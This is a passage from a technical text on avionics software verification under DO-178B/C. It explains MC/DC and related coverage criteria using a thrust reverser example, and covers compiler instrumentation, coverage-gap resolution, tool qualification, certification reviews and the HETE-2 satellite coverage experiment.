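| Condition/decision coverage | Every condition and every decision is true and false | TT, FF | 3: *A*, *B*, and *A and B* |
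| MC/DC | As for condition/decision coverage, and each condition changes the outcome by its own effect | TF, FT, FF | 1: *A or B, but not both* |
| Multiple-condition coverage | Every combination of conditions occurs | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

The row for statement coverage assumes that the decision guards a single statement, which runs when the decision is true. One test is then enough, but it doesn't exercise the false case. Hayhurst and colleagues quote Glenford Myers, who wrote in a well-known testing textbook that statement coverage is generally considered useless. It is nevertheless the only criterion in the table that DO-178C applies at Level C. Levels A to C also have an objective for data coupling and control coupling, which concern how components exchange data and trigger one another.

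Tests can achieve decision coverage of *A or B* while B stays false throughout, so they may not show whether the code uses B at all. Condition coverage requires A and B each to be both true and false, but the tests TF (A true, B false) and FT satisfy it while the decision stays true. Condition/decision coverage requires the conditions and the decision all to take both values, but TT and FF are enough to satisfy it. A and B change together in those tests, so code that wrongly contains *A and B* still gives the right answer both times.

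MC/DC shows the effect of each condition separately. Going from FF to TF changes only A, and going from FF to FT changes only B. The only wrong decision these three tests miss is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one condition is true. Adding TT would catch it.

In DO-178B, a decision is any Boolean expression, wherever it appears. Hayhurst and Veerhusen point out in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that engineers often miss this and look only at branches. In the thrust reverser example, *set_lock* has no branch, but MC/DC still applies because it assigns the value of *(L or R) and I* to the unlock command. MC/DC also requires the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.

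### Independent effect

*Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) describes MC/DC as a response to the need to test complex Boolean expressions extensively. MC/DC requires execution to show that each condition affects the outcome "independently and correctly".

For a precise definition, let *f* be a decision with conditions c₁ to cₙ. Take one test, and work out the outcome with condition *i* set to true and then to false, leaving the other conditions as they are. Condition *i* can affect the outcome in that test if the two results differ:

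**f(c₁, …, true, …, cₙ) ≠ f(c₁, …, false, …, cₙ)**

In the reverser's decision, L (left wheel on the ground) and R (right wheel on the ground) can each affect the outcome only when the other is false and I (throttle at idle) is true. Condition I can affect the outcome whenever at least one wheel is on the ground.

Showing a condition's effect on a decision's outcome takes two tests, called an independence pair. The condition is true in one and false in the other, and the outcome changes. DO-178B's definition requires "varying just that condition while holding fixed all other possible conditions". Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC, because only one condition could have caused the change.

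### The reverser's missing tests

The nine tests for the reverser gave *set_lock* only three combinations of L, R and I: TTT, FFT and TTF. The assignment runs every time, so statement coverage is complete. TTT unlocks the reverser and the other two keep it locked, so decision coverage is also complete. The tests would therefore satisfy the structural coverage criteria for Level B.

For Level A, the tests TTT and TTF show the independent effect of I. No pair shows the independent effect of L or R, because the values for the two wheels always change together in these tests. For the same reason, the mistaken *(L and R) and I* would also pass them.

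To close the gap, the tester returns to requirement HLR-1, under which contact on either wheel is enough. The tester adds two landings on one wheel, TFT and FTT, and expects the reverser to unlock in both. Comparing each with FFT shows the independent effects of L and R, so the five combinations complete MC/DC. If the code contains the mistaken "and", both new tests fail. The tester would have found these tests even when measuring the faulty code, because MC/DC for that code requires the same two combinations.

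Coverage does not help in this way if the programmer leaves out L and writes *R and I*. The original tests pass and achieve complete MC/DC of the two remaining conditions, but the reverser logic does not check the left wheel. Only a check of the tests against the requirements could find this fault, because the tests already exercise all of the code.

The smallest set that achieves MC/DC has four tests. Showing the effect of L requires TFT and FFT, and showing the effect of R requires FTT and FFT, so all three of those tests are necessary. The fourth must show the effect of I, and under the unique-cause definition it can be either TFF or FTF.

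Cutting the tests down to this minimum would miss faults that the original requirements-based tests catch. Neither set includes TTT, so both would pass code that unlocks the reverser when exactly one wheel is down but keeps it locked when both are down. The set with FTF would also pass *L or (R and I)*, which is how a C compiler parses the decision if the programmer forgets the brackets. With that fault, the reverser unlocks at any throttle setting once the left wheel touches the ground. In the original tests, TTT exposes the first fault and TTF exposes the second.

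### Masking and repeated conditions

The unique-cause definition rejects some pairs that seem to show the same thing. Between TFT and TTF, both I and R change, but *L or R* stays true because L is true, so the change in R cannot have caused the change in outcome. Masking MC/DC accepts this pair. It requires the condition of interest and the outcome to change, and the inequality above to hold for that condition in both tests. Under this form, FFT, TFT, FTT and TTF are a fourth-test solution that reuses TTF from the original tests.

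Masking gives requirements-based tests more ways to satisfy the criterion. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, lists three unique-cause pairs and nine masking pairs for one condition in an expression with the same structure as the reverser's. For six-condition expressions from real avionics, an average of about 10 minimal test sets satisfied the unique-cause form and 790 satisfied masking, counting only combinations that could occur. Chilenski recommended masking as the standard form. DO-178C has since widened its definition of MC/DC to allow changes in conditions that cannot affect the outcome. Holloway (2018), in a mailing-list message titled *MC/DC coverage assumptions*, complains of the poor descriptions in DO-178 and says the committee chose to improve the explanation in DO-248C instead.

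Masking is also the usual way to handle repeated conditions. In *(A and B) or (A and C)*, DO-178B treats the two appearances of A as separate conditions, so the decision has four conditions but only three inputs. A test cannot change the first A without changing the second, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible. But while C is false, *A and C* stays false whatever the value of A, so changing the inputs (A, B, C) from FTF to TTF shows the effect of the first A. Similarly, changing them from FFT to TFT shows the effect of the second. The programmer could also rewrite the expression as the equivalent *A and (B or C)*, which allows both unique-cause and masking MC/DC.

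Some expressions cannot be fully covered under either form. In *(A and B) or (A and not B)*, the value of B never affects the result, so no test can close the coverage gap, which is a sign of redundant logic. A copying error that puts R in place of L, as in *(R or R) and I*, leaves a similar gap, which could lead an engineer to the mistake.

Other gaps come from the meaning of the conditions. Chilenski describes an avionics decision that compares a value with a limit when a flag is off, and with the limit minus a margin when the flag is on. To show the effect of the flag's second appearance, a test would need a value above the limit but not above the lower threshold. No such value exists, although the code may be correct.

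### Short-circuit evaluation

Programs often use short-circuit evaluation, which skips conditions that can no longer affect the result. In C, the logical "or" operator skips its right side if its left side is true, and the logical "and" skips it if the left side is false. Ada has both short-circuit operators and operators that always evaluate both sides.

Short-circuit evaluation changes which pairs of tests can show a condition's independent effect, because Chilenski treats a condition that the program did not evaluate as having no influence on the outcome. In the reverser's decision with short-circuit operators, the program evaluates L and I but skips R in test TTT, and it evaluates L and R but skips I in test FFT. L is the only condition evaluated in both tests, so the pair now shows the independent effect of L, although the values for both wheels changed.

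This is defensible for correct code. When L is true, the program never evaluates R, so this decision cannot treat a left-wheel landing differently from a two-wheel landing. But short-circuiting can hide the mistaken "and". In *(L and R) and I*, the program never evaluates R as false during the original three tests. TFT would fill that gap and expose the fault. TFF would also fill it, but the reverser is supposed to stay locked in that case, so the faulty program would pass with complete MC/DC. Under full evaluation, TFF would not fill the gap, because R has no effect when I is false.

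### How many tests, and for how much code

Unique-cause MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* different conditions. The first condition takes two tests, and each further condition can share an existing test but needs at least one new one. Multiple-condition coverage needs 2ⁿ tests if every combination is possible. For three conditions, the difference between four tests and eight hardly matters. Hayhurst and colleagues ask their readers to work out how long it would take to test all the combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second. The answer is nearly 22 years, and printing one line per result would produce a stack of paper about 109 kilometres high. Unique-cause MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests, which would run in less than half a second at the same rate.

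In theory, masking can need fewer than *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions. Each independence pair contains one test with a true outcome and one with a false outcome, so *p* tests of the first kind and *q* of the second form at most *p* × *q* pairs. Each pair can show the effect of only one condition, so *p* × *q* must be at least *n*, and the smallest possible total is 2√*n*, rounded up. For 76 conditions, the minimum is 18 tests instead of 77. Such reductions are rare in real expressions. Masking needed fewer than *n* + 1 tests for only 85 of the 20,030 expressions with up to six conditions that Chilenski could cover.

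Chilenski's 1995 collection contains 20,256 Boolean expressions from the Ada source code of five Level A units, which came from five systems on two aircraft models.

| Conditions in the expression | Expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 |
| 2 | 2,262 |
| 3 | 685 |
| 4 | 391 |
| 5 | 131 |
| 6–10 | 219 |
| 11–15 | 35 |
| 16–20 | 36 |
| 21–35 | 4 |
| More than 36 | 2 |

For the 81% of expressions with a single condition, MC/DC requires no more tests than decision coverage. Another 11% have two conditions, so three of the four combinations are enough. Compared with testing every combination, MC/DC avoids many tests only on the few long expressions, the two longest of which have 49 and 76 conditions. Chilenski found only 72 expressions that needed repeated conditions, fewer than the theory might suggest. Data from five units from the 1990s cannot establish what current software looks like, but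 researchers still rely on these figures.

About a third of the conditions in the sample were comparisons, such as whether an angle is at most 2.0 degrees. MC/DC depends only on whether a comparison is true or false. In the reverser's *read_throttle*, lever angles of 1.9, 2.1 and −5.0 degrees would achieve MC/DC of the idle range, and all three tests would pass even if the programmer had written "less than 2.0" instead of "at most 2.0". Only the boundary test at exactly 2.0 degrees would reveal the mistake. Chilenski proposed extending MC/DC so that tests of a comparison would include equal values and the nearest values on either side.

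### The random-fault calculation

Chilenski also calculated how likely a set of tests is to detect a wrong decision chosen at random. With *n* conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible decisions. Each new test fixes the outcome for one combination and rules out half of the decisions that remain. After *M* different tests, the share of wrong decisions that still pass is

**(2^(2ⁿ − M) − 1) / (2^(2ⁿ) − 1)**

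For all but the smallest decisions, this is very close to 1 in 2ᴹ. A set of *n* + 1 tests therefore misses about 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ random wrong decisions. The reverser's decision has 255 wrong alternatives, and any four different tests would miss 15 of them, or 1 in 17. With ten conditions, 11 tests miss about 1 in 2,048. Two tests can be enough for complete decision coverage, but they miss about a quarter of random wrong decisions, however long the expression is. Complete statement coverage can take only one test, which misses about half.

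These figures depend only on the number of tests, although they make MC/DC look very effective. Any *n* + 1 different combinations would give the same figures, including a set that never showed the effect of half the conditions. Chilenski acknowledges this and leaves open whether the MC/DC rules would find more real errors than the same number of randomly chosen tests. *Comments on the probability model for the modified condition/decision coverage method* examines the claims that rest on the model and proposes experiments to test whether the model is appropriate.

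Programmers do not make wrong decisions at random. The reverser's original three combinations miss only 12% of random wrong decisions, yet they always miss the substitution of "and" for "or". A random wrong decision gives the wrong outcome for about half of all combinations, so almost any test has a good chance of finding it, but a programmer's slip may affect far fewer. Suppose a requirement joins ten conditions with "and", and the programmer omits one of them. The code then goes wrong in one combination out of 1,024, the one in which the omitted condition is false and the other nine are true. Eleven randomly chosen combinations would include it about 1% of the time. A set that achieves MC/DC of the requirement's expression must include it, because no other test can pair with "all true" to show that condition's effect.

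Hayhurst and Veerhusen examined three kinds of coding error in small expressions, assuming that the tests achieve MC/DC of the logic in the requirement. The tests usually catch a wrong operator, although they may miss a mistaken exclusive or unless they include the case where both inputs are true (TT). They also usually catch a wrong operand. If the programmer writes *A and C* instead of *A and B*, six of the eight possible test sets give a wrong result, and a seventh leaves a gap in the coverage of the code. The error goes undetected only when B and C have the same value in every test. Misplaced brackets showed no clear pattern, and some test sets achieved complete MC/DC of both the correct and the incorrect expression while giving the same results for both. Experiments are needed to measure how often such errors occur in practice and how many the tests catch.

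### How a compiler records coverage

Engineers did most MC/DC analysis by hand in the 1990s. Commercial tools then automated it by adding recording instructions to the source code. Compilers have since begun to measure MC/DC themselves. According to Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, the Green Hills compiler added this feature in 2019, Clang in 2023 and GCC 14 in 2024. Kvalsvik wrote the GCC version, which measures masking MC/DC.

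GCC translates a decision with short-circuit operators into a chain of checks and jumps. For the reverser, the program checks L first. If L is true, it jumps to the check of I. Otherwise, it checks R. If R is true, it goes on to check I. Otherwise, the decision is false.

GCC adds two rows of bits for each decision, with one bit per condition in each row. One row records which conditions were true, and the other records which were false. As the program evaluates a condition, the added instructions set the matching bit and erase the bits of any earlier conditions that the new value masks. In the decision (L or R) and I, for example, they erase the bit for L if R is true, and the bits for both L and R if I is false. GCC works out these erasures from the structure of the decision when it compiles the program. After each evaluation of the decision, the program merges the remaining bits into a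 running record. Coverage is complete when every bit in both rows of that record is set.

| Test | Conditions evaluated | Erased | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | L true, I true | None | L true, I true |
| FFT | L false, R false | None | L false, R false |
| TTF | L true, I false | L true | I false |
| FTT | L false, R true, I true | L false | R true, I true |

By this method, the reverser's original tests cover five of the six condition outcomes, missing only "R true". Adding FTT covers that outcome. Adding TFT would not increase coverage, because it follows the same path as TTT. A team that relied only on the compiler's figure could therefore stop without testing a landing on the left wheel only, even though HLR-1 explicitly covers that case.

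The erasures distinguish MC/DC from counting branches in the compiled program. The tests TTT, FFT and FTF make every check in the reverser's decision come out both true and false. But the check of R comes out true only in FTF, where I is false and masks it, so the tests do not show the effect of R. Kvalsvik cites earlier work showing that branch counting is sufficient when the chain of checks forms a tree, with only one route to each condition, but the reverser's decision has two routes to I.

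GCC can use one method for several languages, including C, C++, D and, experimentally, Rust, because it works on the compiled structure. Kvalsvik did not test the method on Ada, the language of Chilenski's sample. Each row holds 32 or 64 bits, depending on the target computer, so the 76-condition expression would not fit. Measurements also depend on which form of the program the tool examines. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement in logic-heavy source code may cover 75% or less of the machine-code statements.

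### Generating minimal test sets

Finding the missing combinations by hand is easy with three conditions but becomes tedious by twenty. A program can search the full table of combinations, but the table doubles in size with each added condition. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) presents a method, Robin's Rule, that avoids this search for expressions in which each condition appears only once. The method rearranges the expression into a standard order, breaks it into small blocks, and uses the operators that join the blocks to fill in a table of exactly *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions. A commercial coverage tool confirmed that the generated tests achieved complete unique-cause MC/DC on all 25 expressions evaluated, 15 of which were derived from the TCAS II collision-avoidance system.

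Lee prefers the unique-cause form because masking gives developers more room to restructure code to make coverage easier. The restriction to conditions that appear only once excludes less than 1% of the expressions in Chilenski's sample.

A minimal set is fragile, however, because each test may be the only one that can complete a particular pair. Lee and Nam (2025), in *EQ-Robin*, give the example *(a and (not b or not c) and d) or e*, which has a set of six tests. In one of them, only *b* and *d* are true. If the real system can never be in that state, the set loses its only pair for *a*, and coverage is incomplete. Replacing that test with one in which only *c* and *d* are true would restore full coverage.

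EQ-Robin looks for such alternatives automatically by reordering and regrouping the expression without changing its meaning. It applies Robin's Rule to each version and stops at the first set of tests that are all possible. If it finds none within its search limit, it suggests extra tests. The demonstration covers a single expression, so it does not show how often the method succeeds on industrial constraints.

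The prototype reads decisions from C source files and supplies only combinations of inputs, so someone still has to trace each combination to a requirement and take the expected result from that requirement.

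## Resolving untested code and obtaining approval

A coverage report shows which code the tests missed, but not why. The team has to explain every gap before it can claim to have met the coverage objective, and the right action depends on the explanation.

### One uncovered branch

In the thrust reverser example, the software could unlock the reverser in flight if a wheel sensor wrongly reported contact. Suppose the coverage report shows that a branch in *read_wheel* never ran. The branch marks a wheel sensor's status as invalid if the sensor reports contact while the radio altimeter reads more than 50 feet. The software ignores sensors with invalid status, so the branch would keep the reverser locked. No test combined wheel contact with an altitude above 50 feet.

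| Explanation | What the engineer finds | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement calls for the check, but nobody tested it above 50 feet | Add a test based on the requirement, and find out why the requirements coverage analysis missed the gap |
| Missing requirement | A programmer saw the hazard and added the check without recording it | Write a derived requirement, send it to the safety engineers, then test it |
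| Wrong requirement | Another requirement makes the software discard altimeter readings above 40 feet, so the branch can never run | Correct the requirements, change the code to match, then test it |
| Dead code | The check is left over from an earlier aircraft and traces to no requirement | Remove it, assess the effect and rerun the affected tests |
| Deactivated code | A setting turns the check on only in aircraft with the altimeter connected | Test it in that configuration, or show that nothing can turn it on by accident if no approved configuration uses it |

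When a requirement is missing, the quickest fix is to write one that describes the code, but the safety engineers still have to judge whether the code's behaviour is safe. If the altimeter sticks at 60 feet after landing, this branch will disable both wheel sensors and keep the reverser locked while the aircraft is on the runway, when the pilots need it.

The gap can mean either that a requirement is missing or that the code is surplus, and someone who knows what the system is supposed to do has to decide which. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) lists every possible mismatch between high-level requirements, design, source code, compiled object code and the final executable, and gives both explanations for source code with no high-level requirement above it. If the code is surplus, DO-178C allows it to stay in the source only if analysis shows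 that it is absent from the executable and the team has procedures to keep it out of later builds.

A gap can also come from a coding error, as in the earlier example *(R or R) and I*. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is *A and (B xor C)*, where "xor" means exclusive or, but the programmer writes *B and (B xor C)*. Four requirements-based tests pass, and they would achieve MC/DC if the code were correct. In the faulty code they leave a gap that no test can close, because B would have to be true in one place and false in the other. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice that the code omits A.

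### Why a test copied from the code does not count

A tester could easily cover the altimeter branch by reading the code. The tester sets the altitude to 60 feet, makes the left sensor report contact, runs the program and sees the status change to "invalid". If the tester records that as the expected result, coverage reaches 100% and the test passes, even if the designers wanted a limit of 500 feet or no check at all.

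Structural testing takes its test scenarios from the code. One reason DO-178B does not accept it as a substitute for requirements-based testing is that such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, according to an official clarification of the standard that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce.

A coverage report may still prompt a new test, as long as the inputs and expected result come from a requirement. This rule is hard to enforce because a team can write a test from the code and link it to a related requirement afterwards. One sign of this is an expected result that contains an internal value not found in any requirement.

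### What the text demands

Practitioners disagree about how much testing the coverage objectives require. In a mailing-list discussion about using Linux in safety-critical systems, Dewi Daniels wrote that DO-178C does not require 100% structural coverage through unit (low-level) tests. Steve Tockey objected that the standard's tables plainly require structural coverage at Levels A to C, and that unit tests are often the only practical way to get it. In *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, Daniels (2024) replied that tests of the integrated software and hardware count too, and that the earlier message should have read "through unit tests alone". Daniels also cited a note in DO-178C that full coverage often requires testing a component in isolation. Tockey (2024) then fully agreed.

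Daniels had argued that without statement coverage, some code has never run during testing. Paul Sherwood (2024) replied that people can run code while testing software without creating written tests. Sherwood had also delivered a few thousand lines of critical code without unit tests, for systems that then worked for years. Sherwood is right about running code, but unrecorded testing gives an auditor nothing to check. The service record is also limited evidence, because five years without a failure on one machine is about 44,000 hours, which at 95% confidence only shows a failure rate below about one in 15,000 hours.

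Hayhurst and colleagues accept that some sets of tests will fall short of 100% coverage, provided that the team explains exactly which code did not run and why, and documents the supporting analysis. Code that waits for a hardware signal, for example, may need analysis as well as tests, or instead of them.

### Object code, coupling and the target computer

Source code coverage provides little evidence about instructions that the compiler adds, such as the check an Ada compiler may insert to confirm that a number is within its permitted range. At Level A, the team must identify object code that does not trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that this extra verification applies only to the untraceable code, despite a common belief that the team must measure MC/DC on all the object code. LDRA, which sells testing tools, describes adding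 recording instructions to the assembly code, running the tests to find statements or branches that the compiler added or altered, and writing a few more requirements-based tests for them.

Measuring everything at the object-code level would not solve the problem. Chilenski and Kurtz found 30 kinds of mismatch that could indicate an error. Source coverage, object-code coverage and coverage of the final executable each had the advantage in a different four, and none was better in the other 18. They also found that object-oriented languages can need more checking than the Level A rule requires, because their compilers generate code to create and destroy objects and to choose which version of a function to call. They concluded that teams using object-oriented features at Levels A to C need either a mix of source and object-code coverage, or object-code coverage with tracing back to the source.

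Components that each have complete coverage can still fail together because of data or control coupling between them. In the reverser, *set_lock* depends on data from *read_wheel*. If the scheduler runs *set_lock* first, *set_lock* will use a reading that is 20 ms old, even though both functions may have passed all their own tests.

To meet the coupling objective, the team must confirm by analysis that the requirements-based tests exercised these connections (DO-178C, quoted in LDRA's *Understanding and Measuring Data Coupling & Control Coupling*). The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) treats data coupling and control coupling as separate analyses and notes that both depend on designers specifying the interfaces and dependencies. Poor tools made this work difficult in the past, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant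 Software* (2015).

Measuring coverage can alter the program. Added recording instructions take time and memory, so a reverser that normally meets its 100 ms limit may miss it during measurement. They can also make the compiler order two function calls differently. Hardware probes don't require added instructions, but they may record an instruction that the processor fetched into its cache and never executed. The usual safeguard is to run the same tests on the original program and compare the results. Timing evidence comes from running the original program on the target computer.

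Coverage is also a poor guide to faults that depend on timing between tasks, because two tasks can each run every line of their code without one interrupting the other at the moment that causes the failure. Bishop (2024), of the safety consultancy Adelard, reported in the Linux discussion that most of the faults that mattered in one industrial real-time product were concurrency bugs, and was not sure how anyone would test for them.

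### Replacing tests with proof

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical proof to replace some tests. For *read_throttle*, a prover could check whether I is true for every lever angle from 0.0 to 2.0 degrees and false for every other value. This check would expose the special case at 1.3 degrees that the boundary tests miss. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the team must justify every assumption.

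Structural coverage measures tests, so it has nothing to measure where proof has replaced them. A proof also has a blind spot, because it covers every input for the stated property but may reveal nothing about other behaviour in the code. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four checks:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and the team has justified its assumptions.
- The requirements together specify the intended output for every input condition, and the input condition for every output.
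- Data flows from inputs to outputs only where the requirements call for it.
- The code contains nothing that traces to no requirement, and the team has identified any deactivated code.

The data-flow check would find the altimeter branch if it had no requirement, because the wheel sensor's status would then depend on an altitude that no requirement mentions. The check on the requirements as a set depends much more on human judgement, because a prover cannot identify requirements that the designers forgot.

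DO-333 still calls for some tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code does not automatically hold for the compiled program, and a model of the computer may leave out a hardware fault. The FAA does not allow applicants to use DO-333 by itself. Their plan must explain which objectives apply to which components and how the team will satisfy them. EASA adds that formal methods may improve the detection of runtime errors, such as division by zero.

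### How much to trust a tool

A tool needs qualification when nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. DO-178C classifies tools by the harm an undetected error in the tool could do. This classification and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Criterion | Possible effect of the tool | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
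|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its output is part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify omitting or reducing other work | Prover whose results justify leaving out run-time checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could miss an error | Coverage analyser | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

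If a coverage analyser wrongly reports that the altimeter branch ran, the team may miss a problem. The analyser cannot put a fault into the aircraft, though, and the code has still been reviewed and tested against its requirements. A code generator that turns "or" into "and" does create a fault, and teams often qualify a generator so that they can skip reviewing its output. At TQL-1, the tool's developers must therefore show how they built and verified it, with rigour similar to that for Level A software. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to define what the tool must do on the project and show that it does it.

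A compiler's output is part of the airborne software, but teams do not usually qualify the compiler because they test the compiled program. This reliance on testing also explains why Level A requires an extra check on object code that cannot be traced to the source code, since tests of the source structure may not be enough.

DO-330 sets out the evidence required for each tool qualification level (TQL). It is based on the text of DO-178 and leaves each industry free to set its own criteria, according to AdaCore, which sells compilers and verification tools. DO-178B had only two tool categories, development and verification. The FAA accepts many older qualifications, but a verification tool that now needs TQL-4 must be requalified under DO-330.

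### How approval is decided

The applicant's company does much of the checking itself, including the independent verification required at Levels A and B. The authority, or an engineer authorised to act for it, then examines the evidence in stages. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), a staff order that the agency has since revised, describes four reviews, of planning, development, verification and final certification. The FAA may not attend all four, because its involvement depends on the software level and other features of the project.

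The applicant submits a certification plan, an index of the exact versions of the software's files, and an accomplishment summary comparing the work done with the plan. The authority can ask for the remaining evidence but usually samples it. A reviewer may choose a few requirements, follow their trace links to the code and tests, and check that the recorded results match.

Small samples find common problems but often miss rare ones. If one link in ten is wrong, as Niu and colleagues found in their car project, a random sample of 20 links has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong link. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18%, and the reviewer would have to sample about 300 links to raise it to 95%. An audit that finds no wrong links is therefore better evidence about the team's general discipline than about any particular requirement.

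Software can gain approval with known faults. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) covers systems whose failure could have major, hazardous or catastrophic effects. It counts a problem report as open until someone has formally reviewed the solution, even if the team has already corrected the fault and verified the correction. Each open report gets the highest class that applies:

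| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | The problem could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules |
| Functional | The problem could affect a function, without reaching the significant class |
| Process | The team departed from its process, with no possible effect on safety or function |
| Life cycle data | A document or other record is deficient, with no failure in the process |

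The team must resolve a significant problem before approval unless a mitigation or justification makes its safety effect acceptable. The summary of each open report describes the problem and when it occurs. For significant and functional problems, it also gives any mitigations and any limits on the equipment's operation. Because a supplier may not know how its equipment will affect a particular aircraft, it must classify as significant any problem that could be functional in one installation and significant in another.

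### A reviewer's procedure

Hayhurst and colleagues wrote six assessment steps for people who review testing under DO-178B. The first two steps belong to the planning review. The third starts in the planning review and ends in the verification review, which also includes the last three.

1. Read the verification plans. They should state how the team will test each requirement, who may verify the work, when coverage analysis begins and ends, and what happens when it finds a gap. Warning signs include plans for the wrong software level, instructions too vague to follow consistently, and a schedule that leaves critical functions until last.
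2. List the tools and decide which need qualification. For each one, ask whether it could let an error through and whether anyone checks its output. A tool that appears in the test records but not in the plans needs an explanation.
3. Examine the evidence for the coverage tool. Check that the engineers use the version and settings in the plans, and that someone has assessed how the recording instructions affect the program. Look for undocumented limits. Some tools ignore very long expressions or cannot recognise every Boolean expression in C.
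4. Read the test cases and procedures. Choose some requirements, find their tests, and confirm that the inputs and expected results come from the requirements. Missing expected results, unexplained tests and few robustness tests are all signs of trouble. For a few decisions, work out MC/DC by hand and compare the answer with the tool's.
5. Inspect the team's own review checklists. They should record who reviewed which version, when, what they found and what they corrected. If the checklists omit the coverage tool's known limits, the reviewers probably did not allow for them.
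6. Judge the results. First, check whether all the tests passed, and compare the inputs and outputs for some randomly chosen requirements. Next, read the explanation for every failure and confirm that the team reran the tests after any correction. Then examine each coverage gap. An unexpected drop in coverage with no exact explanation may conceal dead code, an unintended function or a coding error.

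Coverage analysis comes last because its results mean little while tests are still failing or the code is still changing. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, a common mistake is trying to achieve MC/DC before the implementation is stable.

### What reopens a finished file

Any change to approved software requires a change impact analysis, which determines what the change affects and what the team must verify again. According to the FAA's best practices, the analysis starts from a known released version and lists the changes, the problem reports they will resolve and any new functions. It also covers changes to the tools, processor, configuration data and development environment, so a team may need one even if the source code hasn't changed.

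Suppose the manufacturer raises the reverser's idle limit from 2.0 to 2.5 degrees. The trace table links HLR-1 and LLR-2 to *read_throttle* and to tests 1 to 4 and 8. The boundary test now needs values of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 degrees, and the safety engineers must decide whether 2.5 degrees is still safe. The team then runs regression tests on the rest of the software. If a trace link is wrong, the team may omit a test that the change requires.

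A new compiler version affects far more of the evidence, although no requirement changes. It may produce different object code throughout the program, so the team has to reconsider the tests on the target computer and, at Level A, the analysis of untraceable code. The team also has to revisit the evidence when a deactivated function is turned on. For example, if a customer connects the altimeter and enables the check in *read_wheel*, the team needs test results for that configuration.

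Unchanged software can keep its original approval when a manufacturer installs it in another aircraft, if its software level is high enough and its service history is acceptable. The FAA expects the applicant to look for safety-related difficulties in service, mandatory repair orders, and open problem reports that could matter in the new installation even if they were harmless in the first aircraft.

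## Whether MC/DC finds faults: the experiments

Chilenski's random-fault calculation left open whether tests chosen for MC/DC find more real errors than the same number of tests chosen some other way. Answering that takes experiments, and few have been done. Companies rarely publish their test results, so most researchers have seeded faults into programs themselves and counted how many the tests caught.

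### The HETE-2 satellite

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports on tests of real software during its development. HETE-2 was a small science satellite that MIT was building for NASA. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept the satellite pointing the right way and switched between ten modes. A failure could have ended the mission. Dupuy and Leveson first used a simulator to run functional tests derived from the specification, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

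The functional tests alone found many defects, including a threshold that was a thousand times too high and a route out of mode 3 that ignored a required delay. Most of the code these tests did not cover was error handling, because nobody had simulated a failed magnetometer or a data bus fault.

The most serious error the coverage analysis exposed concerned the solar paddles. In an early version of the code, one variable held 1 if the paddles were deployed and 0 if they were stowed. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for "all deployed" became 15. Several places in the code still compared the variable with 1. When all the paddles were deployed, that comparison was false, so the controller used the inertia figures for stowed paddles. The two sets of figures were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved normally and the functional tests passed.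 The coverage report revealed the error because the tests never made the comparison true.

The additional tests found other problems. A bad magnetometer reading crashed the program because the code that handled it used an uninitialized pointer. A fault on one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all the sun sensors. This was sensible for a brief loss of the data bus, but not for the permanent failure of one sensor.

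Dupuy and Leveson conclude that MC/DC found errors that a lower level of coverage could not have found, but their details support a weaker claim. Decision coverage could also have caught the paddle error. Only one problem needed MC/DC, and it would have done no damage if left in the code. They argue that this was luck, because the two errors involved similar expressions, one with "and" and one with "or", and in general decision coverage would not catch such an error. That is plausible, but the experiment is much better evidence for measuring structural coverage at all than for choosing MC/DC over decision coverage.

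Measuring coverage and designing the additional tests took about 40% of the total test time, but most of that work would have been necessary for decision coverage too, because only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions. For the other 89%, MC/DC and decision coverage are the same. The programmers had nested "if" statements instead of combining conditions. Dupuy and Leveson consider this style prone to errors and give the faulty mode 3 logic as an example.

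The study also had no comparison group. A tester who spent the same time simulating sensor failures might have found the same faults without measuring coverage. Some of the new tests exercised checks that were not in the specification, such as one for an impossible bus voltage. Under DO-178B, the team would have had to resolve the missing requirements first.

### How splitting a decision weakens the tests

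The number and difficulty of the tests that MC/DC demands depend on how the programmer writes the code. The thrust reverser's unlock command is *(L or R) and I*, meaning either wheel on the ground and the throttle at idle. A programmer could compute it in two steps:

- *ground = L or R*
- *unlock = ground and I*

The program behaves as before and may be easier to read. But MC/DC now applies to each of two short decisions, so a tester can show the effects of L and R on *ground* at any throttle setting. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes *L and R* in the first step.

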